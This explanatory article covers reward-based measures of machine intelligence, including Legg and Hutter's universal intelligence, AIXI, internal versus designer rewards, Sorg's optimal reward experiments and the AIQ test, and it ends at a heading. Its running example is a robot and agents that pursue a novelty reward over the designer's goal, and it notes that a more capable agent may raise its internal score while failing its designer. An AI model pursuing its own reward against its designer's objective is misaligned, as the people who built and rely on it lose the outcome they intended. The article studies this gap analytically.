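# Measuring an agent's intelligence against its designer's objective or its own internal reward

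## What reward-based definitions of intelligence score

Reward-based definitions of intelligence rate an agent by how much reward it obtains across many different situations. The agent can be a program, a robot, an animal or a person. These definitions use the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. The best-known example is universal intelligence, a formula that Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed in *Universal Intelligence* for measuring the intelligence of any kind of machine.

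Anyone who applies a reward-based definition of intelligence has to decide which reward to count. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to collect food, but the robot's learning program gives it a point for each new place it visits. The robot learns to open doors, finds the gap behind the cupboard, and covers the whole building in an afternoon, but brings back almost no food. It scores very high if the definition counts the robot's internal reward and very low if it counts the engineer's objective.

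### Agent, environment and reward

The framework behind the formula consists of an *agent* and an *environment*. The agent is whatever is being tested, and the environment is whatever it interacts with, which may be as small as a game of noughts and crosses or as large as a world. They take turns. The agent sends *actions*, and the environment sends back *observations*, which carry information about its state, and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 for how good the agent's situation is. The agent can use the whole history of the exchange to choose its next action.

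An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy may be a fixed habit, a learning algorithm or, in Legg and Hutter's example, a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. It may also involve chance. The framework does not depend on how the agent makes its choices.

The Two Coins Game illustrates how an agent interacts with its environment. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The player wins both coins, a reward of 1, for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out.

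Policies in a game of chance can be compared by their *expected value*, the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability. Suppose a player earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing how many heads two fair coins will show, and 0 otherwise. The probability of no heads is 1/4, of one head 1/2, and of two heads 1/4. Always guessing 0 therefore has an expected value of 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.25 per round, as does always guessing 2. Picking a guess at random gives 1/3, and always guessing 1 gives 0.5, the highest expected value any policy can achieve. A player who is wrong half the time may therefore be playing perfectly, and a raw score means little unless the best achievable score is known.

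Bent coins change the answer. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, the values are these:

| Constant guess | Fair coins | Coins that land heads 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1 head | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 heads | 0.25 | 0.64 |

In a game where a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, 2 becomes a better guess than 1 once each coin's chance of heads passes two thirds. A player who always guesses 1 does well when the coins are fair but poorly when they strongly favour heads. A player who counts the heads and switches to 2 when the count looks lopsided will do well in both cases, after a few losing rounds. The measure is supposed to score the second player higher.

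Rewards also arrive over time, so a measure of intelligence needs a rule for how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that. Reinforcement learning usually applies a discount rate, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every round of delay. But the choice of rate can decide which agent scores higher, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure with no such parameter to set. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward, over all time, can never exceed 1.

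The Two Coins Game as described breaks that rule, since it goes on paying for ever. The repair is easy: let a correct guess pay 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The payouts then add up to at most 1, and the expected totals for the three constant guesses with fair coins come out at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 as before. (The decision about how much the future counts has not gone away. It has moved into the environment, in the schedule of payments.)

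### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence rather than from mathematics. They looked for what these definitions had in common: an individual dealing with something outside itself, some notion of success and therefore a goal, and surroundings the individual does not fully know in advance. They had already taken the same steps in brief in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). The resulting definition is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

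The formula represents "ability to achieve goals" as the expected total reward of the agent's policy π in an environment μ, written $V_\mu^\pi$. It represents "a wide range of environments" as the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose response probabilities a computer program could work out. The coin game qualifies because a program can calculate the odds, even though it cannot predict the toss.

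There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all carry the same weight in a sum. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

where E is the set of computable environments with bounded total reward. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity despite its length, because a very short program can print it in a loop. A long string with no pattern has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has weight 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 has roughly a millionth.

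Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. Legg and Hutter want a measure under which choosing the simplest hypothesis succeeds on average, though not every time. In one of their examples, a stranger lays out ten-dollar notes and hands one over whenever the player answers "yes", until the thirteenth "yes", when he pulls out a gun and shoots. A player not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern might say "no" and live. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer given what the player knew, and a score averaged over many environments reflects this better than a single outcome does.

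An agent that acts at random scores low under the formula, but above zero, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, also scores very low. It gets high reward in the chess environment, but chess takes a long program to describe and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward elsewhere. It scores far below a simple learner that only keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation. In a made-up example, a perfect reward of 1 in a single 30-bit environment adds about a billionth to an agent's total, while a mediocre 0.6 in a single 10-bit environment adds about 600,000 times as much.

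AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score on the measure, which grew out of the theory of AIXI. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as starting probabilities. It updates those probabilities with each observation and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Other agents can earn more reward in particular environments, but none has a higher weighted average. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general. For the same reason, the measure defines intelligence but can't be used directly as a test. A practical version would have to run the agent on a sample of environments and use a cruder measure of complexity.

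The measure is nevertheless still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses what it calls the Legg-Hutter score as the formal backing for its notions of human-level AI and superintelligence. It places both on a continuum that ends at AIXI, and adds that its use of the score is "not literal".

Most of the published criticism concerns the weights. The length of a program depends on its language or, more exactly, on the universal Turing machine (the idealised computer) that runs it. Changing the machine alters the weights by at most a constant factor, but this can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter concede the point and expect it to matter little for highly capable agents and simple machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI is the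 most intelligent policy only if it uses the same machine as the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up scores across environments assumes that success in one environment and success in another are amounts of the same thing. The dependence on the machine seems the most serious of these problems for anyone who wants to rank real agents, but agreeing on the weights would not make the food-collecting robot any less puzzling.

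### The goal sits inside the environment

The informal definition mentions goals, but the formula has no separate symbol for them because the goal is part of the environment, μ. In this framework, an environment determines what happens after each action and how much reward the agent receives, and the rule for assigning reward amounts to a goal. Genewein and colleagues describe an environment as a combination of dynamics and a reward function, and the score covers all computable environments with all computable reward functions.

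Legg and Hutter use reward to convey to an agent what it is supposed to achieve. They object that building the goal into the agent "limits each agent to just one goal", and they wanted flexibility. Explaining the goal in words would require an agent that understands language, and explanation doesn't get far even with a dog. With reward, their compromise, the agent always has the narrow goal of getting more reward, just as a dog in training always wants the next treat, but the trainer can set any broader goal by choosing what to reward. They also mention the drawback that an agent that does badly may have failed to solve the task or may only have failed to work out what the task was.

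Universal intelligence gets much of its breadth from treating the same surroundings with different rewards as different environments. For example, a building where a robot is rewarded for each item of food is one environment, and the same building where it is rewarded for each new place it enters is another, with its own description, complexity and weight. The measure adds up performance over both, over every other computable reward rule in that building, and over every other building. A high scorer therefore has to cope with changes of goal as well as changes of surroundings.

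Legg and Hutter did not have to combine goals with environments. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) restates their formula and then gives a variant with one set of weights for environments and another for goals within each environment. The agent in that variant receives the goal as an extra input. An evaluator who cared only about food could put all the weight for the building on food. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) themselves said that the most accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and gives out reward accordingly. They pointed out that a universe contains no rewards for anyone, and that in humans the interpreting happens inside the body, as when a hot stove hurts. They made the goal system part of the environment for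 convenience. Making it part of the agent would have raised another problem, since an agent in full control of its reward could give itself the maximum.

In the environment that rewards food, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the amount of food the robot is expected to collect. The points it gives itself for visiting new places are not in the formula, which takes in only the policy and the environment's reward. Those points affect the score only through the behaviour they produce. Exploration in itself does not hurt the robot's score, since AIXI explores too. But as Genewein and colleagues note, AIXI explores only while it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later, and stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. A novelty bonus has no such limit, so the robot keeps opening doors after it has learned where the food is.

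### External score and internal score

Legg and Hutter could leave out the robot's own points because they assumed that the agent's goal is to maximise the reward the environment sends. This holds by construction for AIXI, which plans to maximise the same reward that the evaluator adds up. Many other agents don't try to maximise that reward, and some ignore it altogether.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explicitly distinguish an agent's goals from its designer's. They treat choosing the agent's goals as a design problem whose aim is to serve the designer's goals. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, divides reward-based definitions by whether the reward comes from outside the subject or from within. In one of Chen's examples, a child who dislikes marshmallows is a poor subject for an experiment that uses them as rewards.

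An agent's **external score** is its performance on an objective set outside it. For a machine, this is usually the designer's objective, meaning what the person who built or trained it wants its behaviour to achieve. For an evolved creature, it is fitness, meaning reproductive success or, in a simulation, the number that stands in for it. An agent's **internal score** is its performance on either its internal reward or its learned goal. The internal reward is the signal that the agent's learning or planning is set up to increase. The learned goal is what a trained agent pursues in its behaviour, which may match neither the designer's objective nor the reward used in training.

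An agent's external and internal scores are both expected totals under its policy, but the external score totals what its designer wants and the internal score totals the agent's own reward. Suppose a robot is designed to bring back food but its internal reward is for visiting places. In a building with 20 items of food and 100 places to visit, it brings back 2 items and reaches 95 places on an average run. As fractions of the available totals, its external score is 0.10 and its internal score is 0.95.

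## Separating the designer's objective from the agent's own reward

Before scoring the food-collecting robot, an evaluator needs a list of every objective attached to it, and there are more than two.

The designer's objective, food brought back, starts as the engineer's own preference, and people often know their preferences less well than they think. Sorg (2011) gives the example of a self-driving car in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis on choosing rewards for machines. The car's designer penalises crashes and rewards arrivals, then finds the car driving on the shoulder because the reward doesn't penalise that.

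The programmed reward is the designer's objective written in a form a computer can calculate. For the car, it is a formula that covers crashes and arrivals but not use of the shoulder. For the robot, it might be the weight of whatever lands in a tray, so a stone would raise the reward just as a loaf would.

Reinforcement learning researchers usually make the internal reward identical to the programmed reward, so they use the same function to evaluate the agent and to guide it. The robot that earns points for visiting new places is an exception. Even when the reward at each moment is the same, the designer and the agent may add it up differently. Sorg notes that designers often judge an agent by its undiscounted total reward but have the agent discount later rewards, because a popular learning algorithm needs discounting to work reliably. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the agent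 values a meal 100 steps away at about 37% of a meal now, while the designer values both equally.

Nobody writes down a learned goal, so an observer can only infer it from what the agent does. For an evolved creature, fitness takes the place of the designer's objective. Fitness is an awkward standard of intelligence because, as Legg and Hutter remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring.

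Here is the list for the robot and for a squirrel. The learned goals are invented, but an observer might infer goals like these.

| Objective | Food-collecting robot | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective | Food brought back | None |
| Reward as programmed | Weight in the tray | None |
| Internal reward | A point for each new place | Relief of hunger |
| Learned goal | Getting through doors | Burying anything nut-shaped |
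| Fitness | None | Surviving offspring |

### Where the agent ends

Universal intelligence is calculated from the reward that passes from the environment to the agent. Whether that reward reflects the designer's objective or the agent's own depends on where the evaluator sets the boundary between agent and environment.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the agent narrowly as the learner and decision maker and treats everything else as its environment. As a general rule, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. The chapter always places the calculation of reward there, because that calculation defines the task. The agent may know exactly how its reward is calculated and still find the task hard, just as people can know how a Rubik's cube works and still find it hard to solve.

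On this definition the robot's motors, battery and reward circuit are all part of the environment, even though they sit inside its casing. Barto and Şimşek apply this definition to animals in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They place the "critic", the component that gives out reward, in the animal's head, and they split the environment in two. The external environment is the world beyond the skin. The internal environment is everything inside the animal except its learning system, including the critic and the processes that monitor things like blood sugar and temperature. The learning system and the internal environment together make up the organism. A pat on the head becomes a reward only when the internal environment turns it into a signal, so on this account all reward comes from inside the animal.

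Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, use the same division and add a distinction from psychology, where "reward" means an object or event that brings an animal back for more, such as food, and "reward signal" means what neurons in the brain produce in response. Reinforcement learning uses only reward signals. Strictly speaking, its agent only makes decisions, which muscles in the internal environment turn into actions.

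Suppose an evaluator applies universal intelligence to the robot's learner alone. The environment then consists of the building, the robot's body and the critic, and the learner receives a point of reward for each new place. On the figures given earlier, it scores 0.95. If the evaluator instead treats the whole robot as the agent, those points are internal to the agent, so the reward has to come from outside the robot, for instance from the engineer counting food. The score is then 0.10, although the robot and its behaviour are the same in both cases.

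The choice also matters beyond that one building, because the formula adds up performance under every computable reward rule. For the learner alone, each rule amounts to a different critic, and the score reflects how well the learner does under all of them, whether they give points for food or for place. The whole robot, by contrast, has the same critic in every environment. If no outside signal can influence that critic, the robot will behave the same way whether the building rewards food, silence or standing still, and it will do well only where exploring happens to be rewarded. A robot can therefore have very low universal intelligence even if its learner is excellent. The weights change too. If describing the body and the critic takes 20 extra bits, the environment that includes them has about a millionth of the weight of the building on its own.

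Other work suggests that no boundary is uniquely correct. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. For example, an observer could count a stick that a person is holding as part of the agent or leave it out. Important quantities can change with the choice, so each boundary yields a different agent. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) makes a similar point about software. If a program processes its input before passing it to a neural network, that step can count as part of either the environment or the agent. The optimal value function, which gives the highest total reward obtainable after each action in each situation, will generally differ between the two descriptions. Yet many learning algorithms run in exactly the same way under both, so the choice of boundary can change the score even when the machine stays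 the same.

The robot's scores of 0.95 and 0.10 therefore measure two agents, one inside the other, so it makes little sense to ask which score is accurate.

Legg and Hutter's admission that a separate goal system would be more accurate fits this picture. The goal system is roughly Barto and Şimşek's critic, placed outside both agent and environment. Legg and Hutter raised the idea in their 2007 paper in reply to the complaint that nothing obliges the real universe to keep an agent's total reward below 1. With a separate goal system, that limit would be a rule about goals and would imply nothing about the universe. An evaluator using this three-part framework would have to specify whether the goal system was the robot's or the engineer's, although the framework would not determine which to use.

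### The reward in "Reward is enough"

The same ambiguity appears in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. For example, a squirrel that works to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels about the location. On this hypothesis, these abilities all arise because the squirrel needs them to stay fed.

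It is not obvious which reward Silver and colleagues mean. Formally, they mean internal reward, because they define the agent as the decision-making entity alone and count its body as part of the environment. A squirrel's reward is then whatever signal reaches its brain, such as satiation. But they also list reproductive success among the rewards a squirrel might maximise, and describe it as a reward signal that has driven the emergence of natural intelligence. No such signal reaches a squirrel's brain, and the number of its descendants is partly determined after it dies.

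Their discussion of evolution combines the two objectives. Maximising fitness may explain how a baby's brain is set up at birth, and learning from an internal signal that itself serves fitness may explain how it becomes an adult brain. A footnote similarly allows a machine's internal reward to differ from the design goal, provided that someone chose the reward to serve that goal. In other examples the objectives coincide. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, received a reward of 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Its designers wanted it to win, and it learned by maximising a reward for winning.

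Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may matter little for their purposes. They imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and found a pebble-collecting corporation. In a world as complicated as ours, many different rewards would call for much the same abilities.

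An agent's measured intelligence can depend heavily on which objective is used. If the designer of the pebble collector wanted a clean kitchen, the agent's internal score would be enormous and its external score about zero. The pebble example gives some support to the internal score. If almost any reward requires the same abilities, then success at the agent's own reward is evidence that it has them, while failure at someone else's objective may only mean that it was pursuing a different goal. But this argument depends on a rich environment, because in a simple one an agent might earn its reward by pressing a single button.

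Silver and colleagues also differ from Legg and Hutter in locating general intelligence in the pursuit of a single reward in a single complex environment, whereas universal intelligence adds up performance over many environments and goals. An evaluator who followed Silver and colleagues would count only one reward, so a bad choice of reward would not average out. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replies to them and disputes their reliance on a scalar reward, meaning one expressed as a single number. If a designer cares about several things that do not reduce to one number, measuring an agent against the designer's objective is already difficult, even before its internal reward is considered.

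### Why designers separate the two on purpose

So far the gap between the designer's objective and the internal reward may look like an accident or a mistake. Often it is deliberate.

A designer rarely knows the best behaviour in advance and so cannot program it directly, but can give the agent a goal and let it work out what to do. The natural choice is the designer's own goal. Sorg and colleagues say that researchers who make this choice are "confounding" the designer's goals with the agent's. They accept that using the same goal keeps design simple and that choosing a separate reward has a drawback, but they argue that the benefits often outweigh it because real agents have limits. An agent may plan only a few steps ahead, forget what it has seen, or learn too slowly for its lifetime. A different goal can lead such an agent to behaviour that it would never find by pursuing the designer's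 goal directly.

A chess program that receives reward only for winning has very little to learn from, since the reward comes at most once per game. Sorg suggests also rewarding it for taking the opponent's queen. The designer does not value this capture for its own sake, but it usually helps the program win, and the reward for it arrives sooner. A designer can also reward an agent for learning, or penalise it for entering situations it predicts badly, a penalty Sorg compares to anxiety.

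Evolution seems to have done something similar. Sorg cites Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that people go on fearing a snake after being told it is harmless because they are poor at telling snakes apart and a mistake can kill. A general fear of snakes makes up for this missing knowledge, and someone who knew snakes perfectly would have no use for it.

Barto and Şimşek warn that an agent given extra rewards for exploring or learning may pursue them at the expense of the task, as the food-collecting robot does. They suggest letting the extra rewards fade over time, or confining them to an early developmental phase.

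### The optimal reward equation

Choosing an internal reward can itself be set out as a mathematical problem. Sorg and colleagues write $R_E$ for the objective reward, which expresses the designer's goals, and $R_I$ for the internal reward. Each assigns a number to the agent's situation at every step, and each comes with a rule for adding the numbers up. The designer looks for the internal reward that makes the agent do best by the designer's standard. In this notation, the equation in Sorg's thesis is

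$$R_I^{*} = \arg\max_{R_I \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, U_{R_E}(h) \;\middle|\; h \sim M\langle G(R_I)\rangle \,\right]$$

It is easiest to read from the right:

- $G(R_I)$ is the agent, with everything about it fixed except its internal reward.
- $M$ is the environment, and $M\langle G(R_I)\rangle$ is what happens when that agent acts in it. Chance may play a part, so this is a spread of possible histories.
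- $h$ is one such history, the full record of what the agent observed and did.
- $U_{R_E}(h)$ is the objective return, meaning the designer's reward along that history, added up by the designer's rule. In the foraging experiments below, for example, it is the average reward per step.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value over all possible histories.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of internal rewards that the designer is willing to consider.
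- $\arg\max$ picks out the member of that set for which the expected value is highest.

The result, $R_I^{*}$, is the optimal reward function. Suppose the engineer tries three internal rewards in the building with 20 items of food. With a point for each item, the robot brings back 1 item on average, because it rarely finds food to learn from. With a point for each new place, it brings back 2. With a mixture of the two, it brings back 9, so the mixture is the optimal reward of the three. The 95 points the robot earned from visiting places don't count, because the equation doesn't sum $R_I$. The internal reward affects the result only by changing what the agent does.

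The equation implies that if the set $\mathcal{R}$ includes the designer's own objective, the optimal reward function can never do worse than that objective, since the designer could have chosen it. In many of these studies, the researchers searched for the optimum by brute force, running simulated agents with one candidate reward after another.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first set out the problem in evolutionary terms. They replace the objective return with fitness, averaged over the environments a creature might be born into. Sorg shows that the two versions are equivalent, because a range of environments can be treated as one environment that begins with a random draw. In one of the 2009 simulations, an agent gained fitness only by eating, but could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 internal rewards tested, the best gave −0.05 for being hungry and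 thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one penalised thirst in this way, although drinking did not directly increase fitness. A later simulation with boxes of food produced a reward for opening boxes.

The optimal reward also depends on how long the agent has to learn. In an experiment in Sorg's thesis, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid can eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry a worm across the grid and use it to catch a fish worth 1.0. Fishing is much harder to learn. Sorg searched for the best internal reward for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, the best reward produced an agent that ate almost only worms. From 26,000 steps, it produced one that fished, although the values of worms and fish to the designer did not change with lifetime. The optimal reward also beat the best version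 of the designer's objective at every lifetime, though only slightly at the shorter ones.

### The foraging experiments

Sorg and colleagues tested the idea on agents with specific, known limits. In their first experiment, a simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so $R_E$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise.

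The bird can see the whole grid, including the worm. It learns the effects of its actions by counting what followed each one, and it plans a fixed number of steps ahead, which the researchers varied from 0 to 9. A bird that plans 8 or more steps ahead can find the worm from anywhere, so its planning is in effect unlimited. A bird that plans only 3 steps ahead in a corridor far from the worm sees no reward at the end of any plan, so all its actions look equally good and it picks one at random.

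The alternative internal reward combined food with novelty:

$$R_I = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_E$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The researchers tuned the two β weights separately for each planning depth. The second term is zero for an action the bird took in the same state one step ago, half of $\beta_c$ for one last taken 2 steps ago, and 99% of $\beta_c$ for one last taken 100 steps ago. A bird with this reward keeps trying actions it hasn't taken recently, which makes its search systematic.

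The separate, tuned reward helped a great deal, but only at planning depths between 0 and 8. In some cases a bird with this reward did as well as, or better than, a bird that had the designer's objective and planned two steps further. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so no reward can influence it, and it moves at random. At depth 8 and above, the designer's objective already produced the best possible behaviour.

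The second experiment limited the bird's information instead of its planning. It could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could see the worm only when standing on the same square, and it kept no record of where it had already looked. Sorg and colleagues ran each kind of agent 200 times for 200,000 steps:

| Agent | Worms eaten per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
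| Rewarded with the designer's objective | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Rewarded mostly for actions not taken recently | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded, remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate fewer than two on average over its entire run. Sorg explains that it tends to get stuck, repeatedly trying to explore the same location. The way it learns suggests why. Suppose it eats its first worm at the end of the top corridor. Based on its counts, it now expects food there and nowhere else. The next worm is in another corridor and will stay there until the bird eats it. The bird returns to the top corridor and finds nothing. Its estimate of finding food there drops but never reaches zero, while its estimate for the other two corridors is still zero, so it keeps going back. A bird that moves at random isn't guided by these estimates and eventually finds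 the worm.

The best internal reward had weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for actions not taken recently. With these weights, the bird earns about 0.98 for an action it has not taken for 100 steps, more than six times what it earns for eating a worm. It eats 0.0745 worms per step, so eating adds about 0.011 per step, while any action that does not repeat the previous step adds at least 0.49. Food therefore supplies at most about 2% of the bird's internal reward, unless the bird often repeats the previous step.

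The bird rewarded mostly for neglected actions still finds far more food than the bird rewarded only for food. It beats the random bird by 0.0745 − 0.0060 = 0.0685 worms per step, while the unbounded bird beats the random one by 0.1153 − 0.0060 = 0.1093. Changing the reward therefore closed about 63% of the gap between the random and unbounded birds (0.0685 / 0.1093) without improving the bird's memory or its model of the world.

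Two further foraging experiments gave the agent a faulty model of its surroundings. One grid had a dark room whose two squares the agent could not tell apart, and the other had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. This time the internal reward combined a reward for food, a heavy penalty for places where the agent's predictions kept failing, and a small bonus for trying unfamiliar actions.

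| Worms eaten per step | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's objective | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent that avoids the trap | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

With the designer's objective, the agent kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, or kept trying to push past the fan. With the best internal reward, it took the long way round. A single set of rounded weights worked almost as well on both grids as the weights tuned for each, which suggests that the reward was compensating more for a fault in the agent than for a peculiarity of either grid. The researchers had designed all these grids themselves, so they also tried a standard test problem in which the agent must swing up a two-jointed arm. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip also helped there, at every setting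 except the coarsest.

These results compare agents after the search for a good reward is over. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call this "weak mitigation" of limited computing resources, since it shows only that a helpful reward exists. Finding that reward takes computing power that the designer might have used to build a better planner. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis reduce the problem by having the agent use its experience to adjust its internal reward during its lifetime.

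### What an unbounded agent would gain

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a separate internal reward, because when given the designer's objective it already does as well on that objective as any agent can. (The notation in the 2010 paper refers to the wrong pair of agents for this claim. Sorg's thesis corrects this.) The first experiment is consistent with the conjecture, since the benefit of a separate reward disappeared at depth 8. In the thesis, the claim almost follows from the definitions, because an unbounded designer can choose from every possible way of turning histories into actions, including the best one.

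The conjecture implies that, because every buildable agent has limits, the best available internal reward for many agents will differ from the designer's objective. An evaluator therefore can't treat a gap between the two as a sign of bad design in itself. For example, if a bird earns most of its reward from novelty, it doesn't follow that the bird is bad at finding food or that its designer made a mistake.

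The conjecture also implies that a good internal reward may stop being good when the agent improves. It leaves open that a separate reward could do harm in an unbounded agent, which would maximise whatever reward it had. If that reward were mostly for novelty, the agent might give up worms whenever the two conflicted. A designer who upgrades the planner but keeps the old reward could therefore see the internal score rise while the external score falls.

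The choice of reward also affects how learners rank against each other. If an evaluator gives every learner the designer's objective as its reward and ranks them by worms eaten, the forgetful bird ranks below a bird that moves at random. It ranks well above that bird when each learner instead gets the internal reward that suits it best. Part of this improvement is due to whoever chose the reward, and an evaluator has to decide whether to credit it to the bird.

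## Scoring an agent against its designer's objective

An evaluator can work out an external score without knowing anything about the agent's internal reward. For the food-collecting robot, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the objective. Before any run, the engineer settles that success means the fraction of a building's food that the robot brings back in a day.
2. Sample environments. A single building might happen to suit the robot, so the engineer picks several of the kinds where it will work.
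3. Run the agent. The robot spends many days in each building, because luck affects any one day, and it keeps its own internal reward throughout.
4. Weight the results. Kinds of building that the robot will meet more often count for more.
5. Compare with a baseline. The engineer runs the same robot body in the same buildings with a program that moves at random and, if possible, with the best program available.

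With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Building | Weight | Robot | Random movement | Best program available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| School | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Warehouse | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Weighted total | | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.79 |

The robot brings back twice as much food as random movement does, but this closes only about 8% of the gap between random movement and the best program (0.06 out of 0.73). In the warehouse, it does no better than chance.

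Russell and Subramanian (1995) put the same calculation in general form in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Their utility function U gives a number to a whole history of the world's states, and the value of an agent is

$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\; U(\mathit{effects}(f, E))$$

Here f is the agent's policy, *effects*(f, E) is the history that results when the agent acts in environment E, and p(E) is the probability that the agent will find itself in E. The sum resembles universal intelligence but uses the same objective in every environment, which suits a designer who wants an agent for one purpose. Universal intelligence also sums over every computable rule for giving reward, so it is closer to an average over every designer whose objective is computable.

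### Approximating the universal measure

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned universal intelligence into a practical test by sampling environments. They called the test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Each environment in the test is a random program in BF, a programming language with only eight basic symbols. If a computer picks a program's bits at random, each extra bit makes any particular program half as likely to come up. Short programs therefore turn up more often, and the sampling itself does the weighting that the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ does in the formula. The evaluator only has to take a plain average of the agent's results. (Several programs may produce the same environment, and all of them count, whereas the original formula uses only the shortest.)

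On each turn, the agent's action goes onto the program's input tape. The first symbol the program then writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the second is the observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded programs that never read input, never wrote output, or ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They also dropped the rule that total reward cannot exceed 1, because they couldn't tell whether a random program would satisfy it. Instead, they used fixed-length trials without discounting, since discounting gives the most weight to the early turns, when an agent has learned least.

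Each program starts with one more bit, which determines whether the program's rewards are reversed in sign. An agent that acts at random gains as much with the bit off as it loses with the bit on, so its expected score is zero, which serves as the baseline.

Legg and Veness tested a random agent and several learners. The simplest learner, Freq, keeps an average of the reward that followed each action and ignores its observations. Three others were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The most elaborate was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. In trials of 100,000 turns, scores rose in the order the researchers expected, from the random agent at zero to Freq, the three Q-learners and then MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI's score also rose when it put more effort into planning. In shorter trials, the other agents kept their order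 but MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

These results are encouraging, since a test that ranked Freq above MC-AIXI in long trials would not be very credible. But every learner in the experiment was built to maximise the reward that the test added up. AIQ therefore gave sensible results for agents whose internal reward was the evaluator's objective, but the experiment provides no evidence about agents for which the two differ.

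### The case for an outside standard

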